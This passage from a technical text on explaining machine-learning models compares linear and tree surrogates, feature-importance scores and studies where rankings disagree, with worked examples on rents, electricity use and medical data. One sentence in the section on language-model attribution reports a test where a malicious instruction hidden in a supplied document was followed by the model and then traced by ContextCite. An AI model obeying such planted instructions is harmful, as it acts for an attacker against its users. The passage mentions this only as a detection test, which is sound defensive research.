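Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure fidelity as the surrogate's R squared, with the model's outputs in place of real outcomes:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j [f(x'_j) - g(x'_j)]^2}{\sum_j [f(x'_j) - \bar f\,]^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output over the artificial cases. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0. Negative scores are possible.

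One study used three kinds of local surrogate to explain a neural network's predictions on eight datasets. One kind, a neural decision tree, uses gradual splits instead of the abrupt ones in an ordinary tree.

| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
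| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The ordinary tree beats the linear surrogate on six datasets and loses clearly on the other two, so neither is safer in general. In *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (2022), which generates the artificial cases differently, the linear surrogate was slightly ahead, for example by 0.93 to 0.92.

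A surrogate can give nearly the same scores on every run and still have low fidelity. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also repeated each explanation with new random cases and measured how similar the scores were, with 1 meaning identical proportions. The linear surrogate's similarity was at least 0.98 on every dataset. It was 0.999 on California housing, where the surrogate did not explain 70% of the variance in the network's outputs.

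Whether a tree surrogate outperforms a linear one can also depend on the error measure. *LIMEtree* (2020) fits one tree to several classes at once, whereas LIME needs a separate linear surrogate for each class. One version of the tree performs about as well as LIME under LIME's error measure and better under the measure designed for LIMEtree.

A surrogate's fidelity score also holds only for the kind of cases used to measure it. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (Lahiri and Edakunni, 2020) tested surrogates on two sets of artificial cases around the same points. LIME's sampler generated one set, and a neural network that imitates real data generated the other. On a heart disease dataset, the paper's tree-based surrogate matched the model's label for 98% of the realistic cases, which it was trained on, but only 74% of LIME's cases. LIME's linear surrogate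 matched the label for 89% of LIME's cases and 72% of the realistic ones.

For numerical predictions, the score is the surrogate's typical error divided by the standard deviation of the model's outputs, so a surrogate scoring 1 is no better than predicting the average. On a forest fire dataset, the tree-based surrogate's score rose from 0.55 on its own cases to 14.29 on LIME's.

### When higher fidelity gives a worse ranking

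Suppose a pricing model adds €300 to the rent of flats larger than 70 m² and uses no other input. The flats' areas are spread evenly from 40 to 100 m². Of the flats above 70 m², 95% have two bathrooms, and of the smaller ones, 95% have one. An analyst fits linear surrogates to the model's prices for these flats.

| Linear surrogate | Standardised coefficient, area | Standardised coefficient, bathrooms | Fidelity |
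|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 0.87 | – | 0.75 |
| Area and bathrooms | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Adding the number of bathrooms to the linear surrogate raises its fidelity but ranks that input first, even though the model never uses it. A straight line in area can't reproduce the model's jump at 70 m², but the number of bathrooms jumps at nearly the same point, so least squares uses it to approximate the model's jump. Fidelity depends only on how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, and when inputs are correlated, a surrogate can match them by using the wrong input.

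When inputs are correlated in real data, an analyst may be unable to tell which one matters, but here the analyst can query the model on new combinations. If these artificial cases vary area and bathrooms independently, the coefficient for bathrooms drops to zero. Fidelity also falls back to 0.75, even though this surrogate is the one that ranks the inputs correctly.

The drawback, as with marginal SHAP values, is that some artificial cases hardly exist in practice, such as flats of 42 m² with two bathrooms, and a more complicated model may give erratic predictions for them. A tree surrogate doesn't need the number of bathrooms to make up for a poor fit, because one split at 70 m² reproduces the model exactly. But if two inputs would split the cases in the same way, the tree can still pick the wrong one.

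### Global trees and linear model trees

A global surrogate tree approximates the model over all cases. Sokol and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Craven and Shavlik on extracting trees from trained neural networks.

The MDI scores of such a tree add up to the variance it explains, so dividing their sum by the variance of the model's outputs gives its fidelity on the training cases. Suppose three inputs have MDI scores of 30, 15 and 5, and the model's outputs have a variance of 80. Fidelity is then 50/80, or about 0.63, and the remaining variance of 30 is not yet assigned to any input. Because 30 is more than the gap of 15 between the first two inputs, a deeper tree could reverse their order. If the output variance were 60, only 10 would remain, and further splits couldn't change which input ranks first.

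A linear model tree combines the two kinds of surrogate. It divides the cases with a few splits and fits a separate linear model in each leaf. The splits show which cases each explanation applies to, and the coefficients in each leaf rank the inputs for those cases.

Lahiri and Edakunni use a surrogate tree that ranks inputs separately in each leaf to explain a random forest trained on 10,000 loans with 75 inputs. One applicant, who had opened 24 accounts in the past 24 months and had a credit utilisation of 78, fell in the leaf for more than 3.5 recent accounts and a utilisation of at most 81.4. Had the utilisation been above 81.4, with everything else the same, the applicant would have fallen in a different leaf with different inputs in the top five. An ordinary linear surrogate would have given one ranking, with no such limit on where it applies.

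They also fitted several surrogates to the same LIME-generated cases from seven datasets. The linear model tree had higher fidelity than the linear surrogate on all seven. On Pima, a diabetes dataset, the tree matched 97% of the model's labels, against 90% for the linear surrogate. They measured fidelity on the cases used for fitting, which favours the more flexible surrogate.

In a separate test of whether the rankings were right, Lahiri and Edakunni trained a shallow decision tree as the model to be explained, so they knew which inputs were on each case's path. They then counted how many of those inputs each method placed in the top half of its ranking. On Pima, LIME placed 98% of them there and the linear model tree method 82%. On the other two datasets, the linear model tree method was slightly ahead. The Pima figures show that a method can do well on one test and worse on the other,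 but they don't prove that higher fidelity caused the worse ranking, because they come from different target models and different artificial cases.

### A test with known answers

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, made 24 datasets of 1,000 cases each, with two inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. In half of the datasets, the outcome is yes when exactly one of the inputs is high. In the other half, it is yes when the first input is low. The correlation between the inputs was 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, and the share of wrong labels was 0%, 25% or 50%.

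In the first task, the correct answer is that both inputs matter equally. In the second, Ayad and colleagues give the first input a score of 1 and the second a score equal to its correlation with the first. They compared six explainers, including LIME and a simpler local linear surrogate but no tree surrogate, on decision trees trained on these data.

On average, no explainer matched the correct answers exactly. LIME and the simpler surrogate gave the two inputs similar scores in both tasks. Those scores are about right for the first task, but the second input's score is too high in the second task. Ayad and colleagues therefore advise against both methods when a dataset may contain irrelevant inputs.

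Setting the second input's correct score equal to its correlation is debatable. In the second task without wrong labels, the decision trees gave the first input all of the impurity importance, even at a correlation of 0.9. If the goal is to explain the trees, the second input's correct score is therefore zero, and the benchmark understates the surrogates' error. Random forests trained on the same data at that correlation gave the second input 39% of the importance, so a positive score would be correct for the forests.

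The linear form alone doesn't explain the error. Kernel SHAP, another of the six, also fits a weighted linear model, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate SHAP values. On the second task, Kernel SHAP's scores were on average the closest to those of the other explainers, while the simpler surrogate's were the furthest. The simpler surrogate was the most stable of the six across neighbouring cases.

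### Surrogates for language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often using documents supplied with the question. Here the inputs to rank can be the sentences of those documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with a sparse linear surrogate:

1. Remove a random half or so of the sentences, and repeat this with other random selections.
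2. For each selection, compute the probability that the model would still write the original response.
3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a lasso with one yes-or-no input per sentence, and use the coefficients as scores.

The lasso suits this task because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to fit a surrogate for 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the same procedure to single tokens, sets the lasso penalty to 0.01.

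Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure fidelity with a rank correlation. For each new random removal, they add up the scores of the remaining sentences. They then compare the order of these sums with the order of the actual probabilities. They tested the method on two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 removals, the method matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. When they hid a malicious instruction in a document and the model followed it, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

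A linear surrogate has more trouble when sentences overlap. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the model to give its answer, and score the output as 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the scores are:

| Score | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MDI, tree that splits on sentence 1 first | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
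| Shapley value, starting with neither sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output when only that sentence is missing | 0 | 0 |

The linear surrogate has a fidelity of 0.67 and correctly assigns the sentences equal importance. The tree reproduces the model perfectly, but its MDI is twice as high for the second sentence as for the first because of the order of the splits. A tree can therefore imitate a model more closely than a linear surrogate does but rank the inputs less accurately, unless the analyst replaces MDI with a score that doesn't depend on that order.

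*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks random parts of the input, fits gradient-boosted trees to the language model's outputs, and rewrites the trees as a sum of effects of single inputs and combinations of inputs. Keeping about 200 of these terms preserves nearly all of the trees' fidelity to the language model. The analyst can compute Shapley values and other scores directly from the terms instead of using MDI.

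Tests of the method used film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, and measured fidelity by R squared on 1,000 new masks per example. On average, the boosted trees were about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso. As the number of masks grew, the lasso stopped improving but the trees kept improving. The trees also needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions.

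For $n$ inputs, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or 768 to 3,072 for 64 sentences. That is still far more than ContextCite's 32, so these results don't show that trees would do better with only a few dozen masks.

Boosted trees do well here because important combinations of inputs usually include smaller combinations that also matter. In two of the tasks, dropping one input from one of the strongest interactions left another of the strongest interactions more than 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues showed that greedy trees can learn this kind of structure. The boosted trees did poorly in simulations without it.

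Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, go further and correct for the surrogate's own errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, uses the fact that the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values:

$$\phi(f) = \phi(g) + \phi(f - g).$$

It computes the first term exactly from the surrogate $g$ and estimates the second from the differences between $f$ and $g$ on the sampled cases. If the sample contains every possible combination of inputs, the result is exact for any surrogate. Linear and tree surrogates therefore estimate the same quantity, and any remaining disagreement between them is estimation error.

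Thies and colleagues tested linear and tree surrogates on 54 datasets. The linear surrogate, which included product terms, was competitive with boosted trees and sometimes better. It becomes impractical with many inputs because 100 inputs and all their pairs need 5,050 coefficients. Both surrogates usually had much lower error than ProxySPEX. The correction reliably improved the scores of single inputs, but for interactions it helped mainly with fewer than 30 inputs or very large samples, and otherwise it could add more error than it removed. Many of the tabular tests explained boosted-tree models, which may favour a tree surrogate, but the method also did well on neural networks. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) similarly applies TreeSHAP to a boosted-tree surrogate to score the people whose work was used to train an image generator.

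*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) objects that surrogates come with no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the context interact. Its method instead estimates the model's output after removing each token on its own. If the model's output changes smoothly enough as tokens fade out, the number of model runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the text. The paper tests the method on Llama-3.2-1B. However, removing one input at a time measures something different from ContextCite's random removals. In the example with two interchangeable sentences, even perfectly accurate estimates would give both sentences a score of zero.

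## How often the rankings disagree on real data

The reversals in the earlier sections come from constructed examples, which can make any cause of disagreement arbitrarily strong, so they don't show how common reversals are in practice. The largest direct comparison on real data is *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a March 2026 study that tests one linear model against four tree ensembles on 24 datasets.

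### One linear model and four tree ensembles

The datasets have between 208 and 45,211 cases and between 4 and 856 inputs. On each one, the study trains logistic regression, a random forest and three gradient boosting programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), using default settings and three random seeds. Average test accuracy is 79% for logistic regression and 82% to 83% for the tree ensembles.

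The study then keeps only the test cases for which all five models predict the same class, about 68% of them. For each of these cases, it computes every model's SHAP values and the Spearman correlation between the values for each pair of models. Five models form ten pairs, so this gives 93,510 comparisons.

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosting programs | 0.71 to 0.73 |
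| A boosting program and the random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| A tree ensemble and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

The average is 0.676 for two tree ensembles and 0.415 for a tree ensemble and logistic regression. The two models have different sets of top three inputs in 87.6% of tree-linear comparisons and 76.8% of all comparisons. Since four in ten comparisons are tree-linear, the figure for two tree ensembles must be about 70%. A single unshared input is enough to count as a difference, and the models share none of their top three in only 8% of all comparisons.

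The study also examines the Adult dataset, which is not among its 24 and is used to predict from US census data whether a person has a high income. For 200 people about whom XGBoost and logistic regression make the same prediction, the models' top three inputs differ 99.5% of the time. XGBoost usually ranks marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression usually ranks years of education, sex and age highest.

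The study points out that a fairness audit would flag sex if it were based on the logistic regression, but not if it were based on XGBoost. But the relationship input includes the values "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost can get much of the information in both sex and marital status from it. The lower rank of sex in XGBoost is therefore not evidence that the model treats men and women alike. The coding of the categories may also matter. If marital status is stored as arbitrary numbers, a linear model has to fit one slope to them, while a tree can separate the categories with a few splits.

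### Does the type of model cause the gap?

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* concludes that the type of model determines the explanation, even when predictions are identical. Its evidence that this holds for identical predictions is weak, because it counts predictions as identical if they have the same class label, even if one model predicts a 51% risk and another 99%. The five models also don't all agree on about a third of the test cases, so they are not the same function. If they were, their marginal SHAP values would be the same, since those depend only on the model's outputs and the data.

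A bigger problem is that the study scores the trees with TreeSHAP and the logistic regression with KernelSHAP, so every comparison between them changes the scoring method as well as the model. The two methods can treat unknown inputs differently when inputs are correlated, and they may also explain different outputs, such as log-odds for one model and probabilities for another.

A smaller test in the study uses LIME for all the models. The correlation between tree ensembles hardly changes, at 0.658, but the tree-linear correlation rises to 0.580, and the gap shrinks from 0.261 to 0.078. The study attributes this to LIME's linear surrogates, which make all models look more linear than they are. That may be right, but we would also expect this result if much of the original gap came from mixing two methods. The LIME test also covers only five of the datasets, which could account for some of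 the change. Running KernelSHAP on all five models would have been a cleaner test.

To rule out chance differences in training, the study compares XGBoost models that differ only in their random seed. Their rankings have a correlation of exactly 1.000 on all 20 datasets in this test, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings use every case and every input for each tree, so changing the seed has no effect. If the study kept those settings, it was probably comparing identical models. Caraker and colleagues' breast-cancer models did vary with the seed. Across 50 of their XGBoost models, two inputs with a correlation of 0.96 swapped places in the ranking 42% of the time.

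Other results in the March study also suggest that model type doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Two neural networks have an average correlation of 0.552, barely higher than the 0.525 between linear models and trees in the same experiment. In the main comparison, the random forest agrees noticeably less with the three boosting programs than they agree with each other, although all four are made of trees.

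According to the study's theorem, the gap disappears when there are no interactions, but the U-shaped effect is a counterexample. The study also argues that almost every real dataset with correlated inputs satisfies the theorem's condition, but correlated inputs don't necessarily interact. For example, larger flats can have more rooms even if each room adds the same amount to the rent of every flat.

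As further support, the study reports that tree-linear agreement drops to 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 inputs, where more interactions are possible. However, these datasets may not actually contain more interactions. KernelSHAP's estimates also get noisier with more inputs, because the study used only 1,000 samples per case, even for the dataset with 856 inputs. This noise seems small on average, since repeated KernelSHAP runs on the same case varied about a twentieth as much as different models did.

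### Errors in measuring the agreement

The study illustrates its measure with a defendant from COMPAS, a dataset on predicting whether people will reoffend. These are the ranks that follow from the SHAP weights it prints, with an input that a model doesn't list placed last:

| Input | XGBoost | Logistic regression | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 3 | 4 | 1 |
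| Juvenile felonies | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Sex | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Race | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the rank correlation is 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. The study reports 0.30, which would count as substantial disagreement under its threshold of 0.5, but 0.66 does not. The main reason for the high-risk prediction still differs between the two models, prior convictions in one and age in the other, and that may matter more to the defendant than the correlation.

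The code in the study's appendix, which computes a reliability score from these correlations, also keeps the signs of the SHAP values. This can change the correlations a lot. Suppose one model gives contributions of €50 for a flat's area, −€40 for its distance and €10 for its age, and another gives €40, −€50 and €10. Ranked by absolute value, area and distance swap places between the models, and the correlation is 0.5. With signs kept, both models rank area highest, age second and distance lowest, so the correlation is 1. Keeping the signs can also lower the correlation when two models agree on an input's importance but not on its direction. If the main analysis used the same code, 0.676 and 0.415 measure agreement on signed contributions, which differs from agreement on importance.

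The direction of the difference still holds. Tree ensembles agreed more with each other than with logistic regression, and the difference was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. Other linear models gave similar results, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.47 with the trees and 0.76 to 0.83 with each other. Scoring with LIME gave a gap in the same direction. An analyst who replaces a tree ensemble with a linear model can expect the reasons given for individual predictions to change, often including the top three. It is still unclear how much of that change comes from the model and how much from the scoring method.

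### Several methods on one model

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) showed that the method alone can change a ranking. It compared the scores that several methods give to the same prediction by the same model, so its figures don't show how often a linear model and a tree disagree.

The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that scores can't be compared across methods. Instead, they compared the methods' top inputs (21 people), the order of those inputs (18), and their signs (19).

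Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several cases, so their rankings ran in roughly opposite directions. Agreement was much better in some settings, such as ranking the regions of an image, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90. In a survey that showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, respondents used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose in 86% of the answers.

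### When each model has its own score

Many applied studies compare a linear model's coefficients with a forest's impurity importance, so they too change model and score together. Saarela and Jauhiainen (2021), in *Comparison of feature importance measures as explanations for classification models*, did this for two medical datasets, using logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The first dataset has 30 inputs describing cell nuclei from 569 breast tissue samples. Ten measurements each appear as a mean, a standard error and a largest value. Both models separate malignant from benign samples almost perfectly, but a rank correlation computed from the published scores is only 0.40. Some of the inputs move a long way:

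| Input | Coefficient | Rank | Forest MDI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, largest | 3.170 | 1 | 0.113 | 4 |
| Radius, standard error | 2.207 | 2 | 0.014 | 15 |
| Concave points, largest | 1.185 | 4 | 0.130 | 2 |
| Area, largest | 0.747 | 9 | 0.120 | 3 |
| Perimeter, largest | 0.482 | 14 | 0.145 | 1 |
| Area, mean | −0.020 | 30 | 0.041 | 7 (tied) |

Correlated inputs explain much of the disagreement. The radius, perimeter and area of a nucleus all measure its size. For the largest values of these measurements, the logistic regression gives most of the weight to radius, while the forest divides the importance fairly evenly among all three. Both models use the size of the nucleus, so grouping the three inputs would make the rankings disagree far less.

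The second dataset has 85 inputs on 207 runners, some with knee injuries. Saarela and Jauhiainen counted an input as detected if its score was reliably higher than its score after they shuffled the outcomes. They detected 22 inputs with the forest and 61 with the logistic regression, including 13 with both. This overlap is no larger than we would expect by chance, since two unrelated lists of these lengths would share about 22 × 61/85 = 16 inputs.

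The strength of the muscles that move the leg outwards at the hip shows one way this can happen. The forest gives the left and right sides nearly equal scores, 0.058 and 0.050, and ranks them second and third. The logistic regression has a coefficient of −0.894 for the left side and 0.095 for the right. Neither model predicts well, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. Given one injured and one healthy runner, the forest assigns the injured runner a higher risk 74% of the time, and the logistic regression does so 70% of the time.

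Saarela and Jauhiainen recommend combining several techniques, because a result that different techniques share is more likely to be real. This is reasonable as long as the techniques don't share a weakness.

Two tree-based models can disagree with each other more than one of them disagrees with a linear model. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* ranks inputs for predicting blood clots in hospital patients. Logistic regression and XGBoost, a tree-based model, have the same top five inputs in the same order, starting with whether the patient has a central line (a tube into a large vein). That input isn't in the random forest's top ten. Logistic regression and XGBoost share nine of their top ten inputs, while the random forest shares seven with each of them.

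The study suggests the reason could be that the forest computes importance differently. The inputs that appear only in the forest's top ten are oxygen saturation, temperature and chloride level, all numerical measurements with many possible values, while the central line is a yes-or-no input. If the forest's scores are impurity importances, this pattern is what we would expect from Strobl and colleagues' simulations.

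A similar doubt applies to *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, which uses data on 387 women. A score for knowledge about contraception ranks second in a random forest by impurity importance but is far from significant in a logistic regression, with a p-value of 0.64. The study suggests a curved effect or an interaction, but says it can't confirm either without testing for it. At least two other explanations are possible. The knowledge score may overlap with the women's attitude score, which ranks first in the forest and is significant in the regression, and so add little once attitude is known. Impurity importance may also favour both scores because they have more possible values than inputs such as marital status. A permutation test on held-out cases and a regression without the attitude score would help distinguish these explanations.

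### When both models have the same score

*Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy* is useful because it changes the score and the model separately. These are its rank correlations:

| First ranking | Second ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standardised coefficients | Random forest, SHAP | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, standardised coefficients | XGBoost, SHAP | 0.77 |
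| Logistic regression, SHAP | Random forest, SHAP | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | XGBoost, SHAP | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression, standardised coefficients | Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.85 |

Using SHAP for both models brings the logistic regression's ranking closer to XGBoost's but not to the forest's. The last row compares the rankings from two different scores for the same logistic regression. These differ slightly more than the SHAP rankings of logistic regression and XGBoost do, so in this case changing the score affected the ranking about as much as changing the model.

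All three models rank the same six inputs highest, and only the fourth and fifth ever swap places. Five of the six are yes-or-no findings, such as whether a scan shows tiny calcium deposits. An input with two values can't have a curved effect, so one common cause of disagreement doesn't apply to them.

However, agreement over the full ranking can hide disagreement at the top. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and gradient boosting to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air or by land and sea. They used KernelSHAP for every model, which avoids the main flaw in the March study. The data cover 5,964 shipments and 47 inputs, most of which indicate the destination country.

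The correlation between the global rankings of any two models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and was lowest for logistic regression and boosting. These figures are high because most of the countries have little importance in every model. To compare the top fives, Balfaqih and Arief divided the number of inputs in both lists by the number in at least one. The average was 0.44, or about three shared inputs out of five, and the pairs ranged from one shared input to all five.

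Retraining the same kind of tree ensemble changed its top five much less, with an average overlap of 0.80 for boosting and 0.76 for the forest, so chance differences in training can't explain most of the disagreement between models. The rankings also described the models reasonably well. Replacing a model's top five inputs with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random inputs.

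Like logistic regression, the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination, especially Nigeria and Zambia, even though they are non-linear. The largest network and both tree ensembles relied more on the shipment's quantity, unit price, weight and value. These three models were also more accurate, so the difference may depend more on how flexible a model is than on whether it is made of trees.

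Single decision trees appear less often in such studies than ensembles. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (Ombiro and Shibwabo, 2026) uses SHAP to explain models that detect shade on solar panels, including a single decision tree. Panel voltage ranks first for the decision tree, the random forest and XGBoost, but fifth for logistic regression, although the tree and the logistic regression are both 82% accurate.

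One reason could be that the 29 inputs also include the grid voltage minus the panel voltage, which carries nearly the same information as the panel voltage because the grid voltage is almost constant. Ombiro and Shibwabo use logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which tends to split the weight between such inputs, so each ranks lower. A random forest given only the panel voltage reached 88% accuracy, more than any of the models with all 29 inputs, so fifth place understates how informative the panel voltage is in these data. But part of that information comes from how the data were collected, because all the shaded readings were taken in the middle of the day, while many of the others were taken earlier or later.

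They also warn that their SHAP values are in log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost but in probabilities for the other models. The scores are therefore on different scales, even though every model uses SHAP. Converting each model's scores to shares of its total makes the bar charts easier to compare but doesn't remove this difference.

The clearest reversal between a single tree and a linear model comes from research on how people read charts. Jiang, Bearfield and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Induced Groupings and How To Find Them*, asked people to mark the points in a dot plot that seem to belong together. They then trained a logistic regression and a tree with at most three levels to predict whether people would see a set of points as a group. These are the mean absolute SHAP values:

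| Input | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the outlines of the set and the other points | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Distance from the other points, relative to the set's size | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Horizontal gap to the other points | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Vertical gap to the other points | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Slope of a line through the set | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Error of that line | 0.00 | 0.19 |

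The error of the line ranks last in the logistic regression but second in the tree, and the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.21. In a second experiment, where people were told that the points stood for brands of fertiliser, the correlation was 0.58.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the zero to overlapping information. They trained one tree only on the inputs about lines and another only on the inputs about clusters, and each was right on 77% of the test sets in the first experiment. A model with all the inputs can therefore rely on either kind.

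The way Jiang and colleagues chose their negative examples may also have contributed. To count as a non-group, a set had to have an above-average line error and no overlap with the outline of the other points. The first condition is a threshold, which suits a tree better than a linear model. So the tree's high score for line error may partly reflect this selection rule, and not only how people see groups.

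## Finding the cause of a disagreement, and what a ranking can support

When a linear model and a tree rank the same inputs differently, an analyst can check the possible causes one at a time, starting with the cheapest check:

1. Confirm that both models predict the same quantity and that neither ranking depends on units. If standardising the coefficients changes the order, units caused part of the disagreement.
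2. Compare accuracy on held-out cases, or fidelity if the models are surrogates. If one model is much worse, it misses something, and its ranking can't show how important the missing part is.
3. Apply one score, such as permutation importance, to both models. Any disagreement that disappears came from the scores, and the rest comes from the models.
4. Score correlated inputs as a group. If the models agree about the group, they differ only in how they divide shared information.
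5. Add squared terms and products to the linear model. If its accuracy and ranking move towards the tree's, the cause is a curved effect or an interaction.
6. Refit both models on resampled data. If two inputs keep swapping places, the data can't settle their order.

These checks can't reveal an effect that both models miss, such as the product of two inputs that each have no effect on average. To find such an effect, the analyst has to compare both models with a more flexible model.

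### The checks on one case

Suppose an energy supplier wants to know what drives daily electricity use in kilowatt-hours. It records outdoor temperature, floor area, number of rooms and number of residents. The true relationship, which the supplier doesn't know, is

$$\text{use} = c + 9t^2 - 1.5t + 1.4a + 1.0r + 1.5h + \text{noise}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $t$ is the temperature, rescaled so that 0 °C is −1 and 36 °C is 1, with values spread evenly between them. Area $a$, rooms $r$ and residents $h$ are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their means. Area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8, the other inputs are independent, and the noise has a variance of 4.6. Use is high on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of cooling.

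The supplier fits a linear model and a random forest. The table gives large-sample scores, assuming that the forest learns the formula and that its MDI divides shared variance as LMG does.

| Stage | Linear model | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Start: raw coefficients and MDI | Residents 1.2, rooms 0.8, temperature 0.08, area 0.06 | Temperature 7.95, area 2.77, rooms 2.43, residents 2.25 |
| Check 1: coefficient × standard deviation | Residents 1.5, area 1.4, rooms 1.0, temperature 0.87 | Unchanged |
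| Check 3: permutation importance | Residents 4.5, area 3.9, rooms 2.0, temperature 1.5 | Temperature 15.9, residents 4.5, area 3.9, rooms 2.0 |
| Check 4: area and rooms shuffled together | Home size 10.4, residents 4.5, temperature 1.5 | Temperature 15.9, home size 10.4, residents 4.5 |
| Check 5: squared temperature added | Temperature 15.9, home size 10.4, residents 4.5 | Unchanged |

Once the coefficients are standardised, the linear model ranks residents first and temperature last, and the forest does the reverse. In the second check, R squared is 0.41 for the linear model and 0.77 for the forest, so the linear model misses nearly half of the variation that the forest predicts.

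Using permutation importance instead of MDI moves the number of residents from last to second in the forest's ranking. The two models now rank residents, area and rooms in the same order and differ only on temperature, so the earlier disagreement about those three inputs came from comparing coefficients with MDI. Grouping area and rooms shows that home size matters more than the number of residents in both models.

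Adding squared temperature raises the linear model's R squared to 0.77 and moves temperature to first place in its ranking. Adding product terms changes neither the fit nor the ranking, so interactions do not contribute to the disagreement.

If the supplier has only 200 readings, temperature would rank above home size in roughly 98% of resamples. Within the home-size group, the coefficients of area and rooms differ by 0.4 with a standard error of 0.48, so rooms would rank above area in about a fifth of resamples. The supplier can report temperature, home size and residents in that order, but it shouldn't rank area against rooms.

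Sarpong and Commey propose a shorter, four-step protocol for comparing two methods that explain the same prediction. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way, then compares how they treat unknown inputs and which baseline they use. Third, the analyst measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. Finally, the analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

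The first three steps roughly match checks 1 and 3 above. Measuring approximation error is a useful addition whenever a score relies on sampling, as KernelSHAP does. But the protocol ends once the analyst has established that a disagreement is real. With two different models, the analyst also has to compare their accuracy and find out which effects each can represent.

### Kinds of irrelevance

The third check assumes that the analyst knows which score to apply, and that depends on the question. Raskutti and colleagues make the question precise by asking what a score of zero should mean. They define several kinds of irrelevance:

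| Kind | An input is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | Changing it never changes the model's output |
| Marginal | On its own, it carries no information about the outcome |
| Conditional | It adds no information once the other inputs are known |
| Risk-based | The best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without it |
| Causal | Changing it would not change the outcome |

Suppose temperature affects electricity use only through the hours that heating and cooling run, and the supplier records those hours too. Temperature is then conditionally irrelevant, because it adds no information about use once the hours are known. It is still causally relevant, since a colder day means more heating.

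Raskutti and colleagues also prove when two kinds of irrelevance coincide. If an experimenter assigns an input at random, marginal and causal irrelevance are the same. If an input is independent of the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The reverse fails for the two coins that predict an outcome only together, because each is marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant. Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the type of model is flexible enough and the error measure covers the whole distribution of outcomes. Squared error assesses only the predicted average, so leaving out an input that affects how variable electricity use is, but not its average, doesn't increase a model's error.

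Some scores match one of these definitions exactly. For example, the loss of accuracy after refitting without an input is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant in the risk-based sense. Raskutti and colleagues argue that MDI matches none of the definitions. Duplicated inputs can both get positive MDI in a forest, although each is conditionally irrelevant. In the two-coin example, the first coin a tree uses gets zero MDI although the tree's output depends on it, and the second gets positive MDI although it is marginally irrelevant. Knowing whether an input's MDI is zero or positive is therefore not enough to answer any of the questions in the table without further assumptions.

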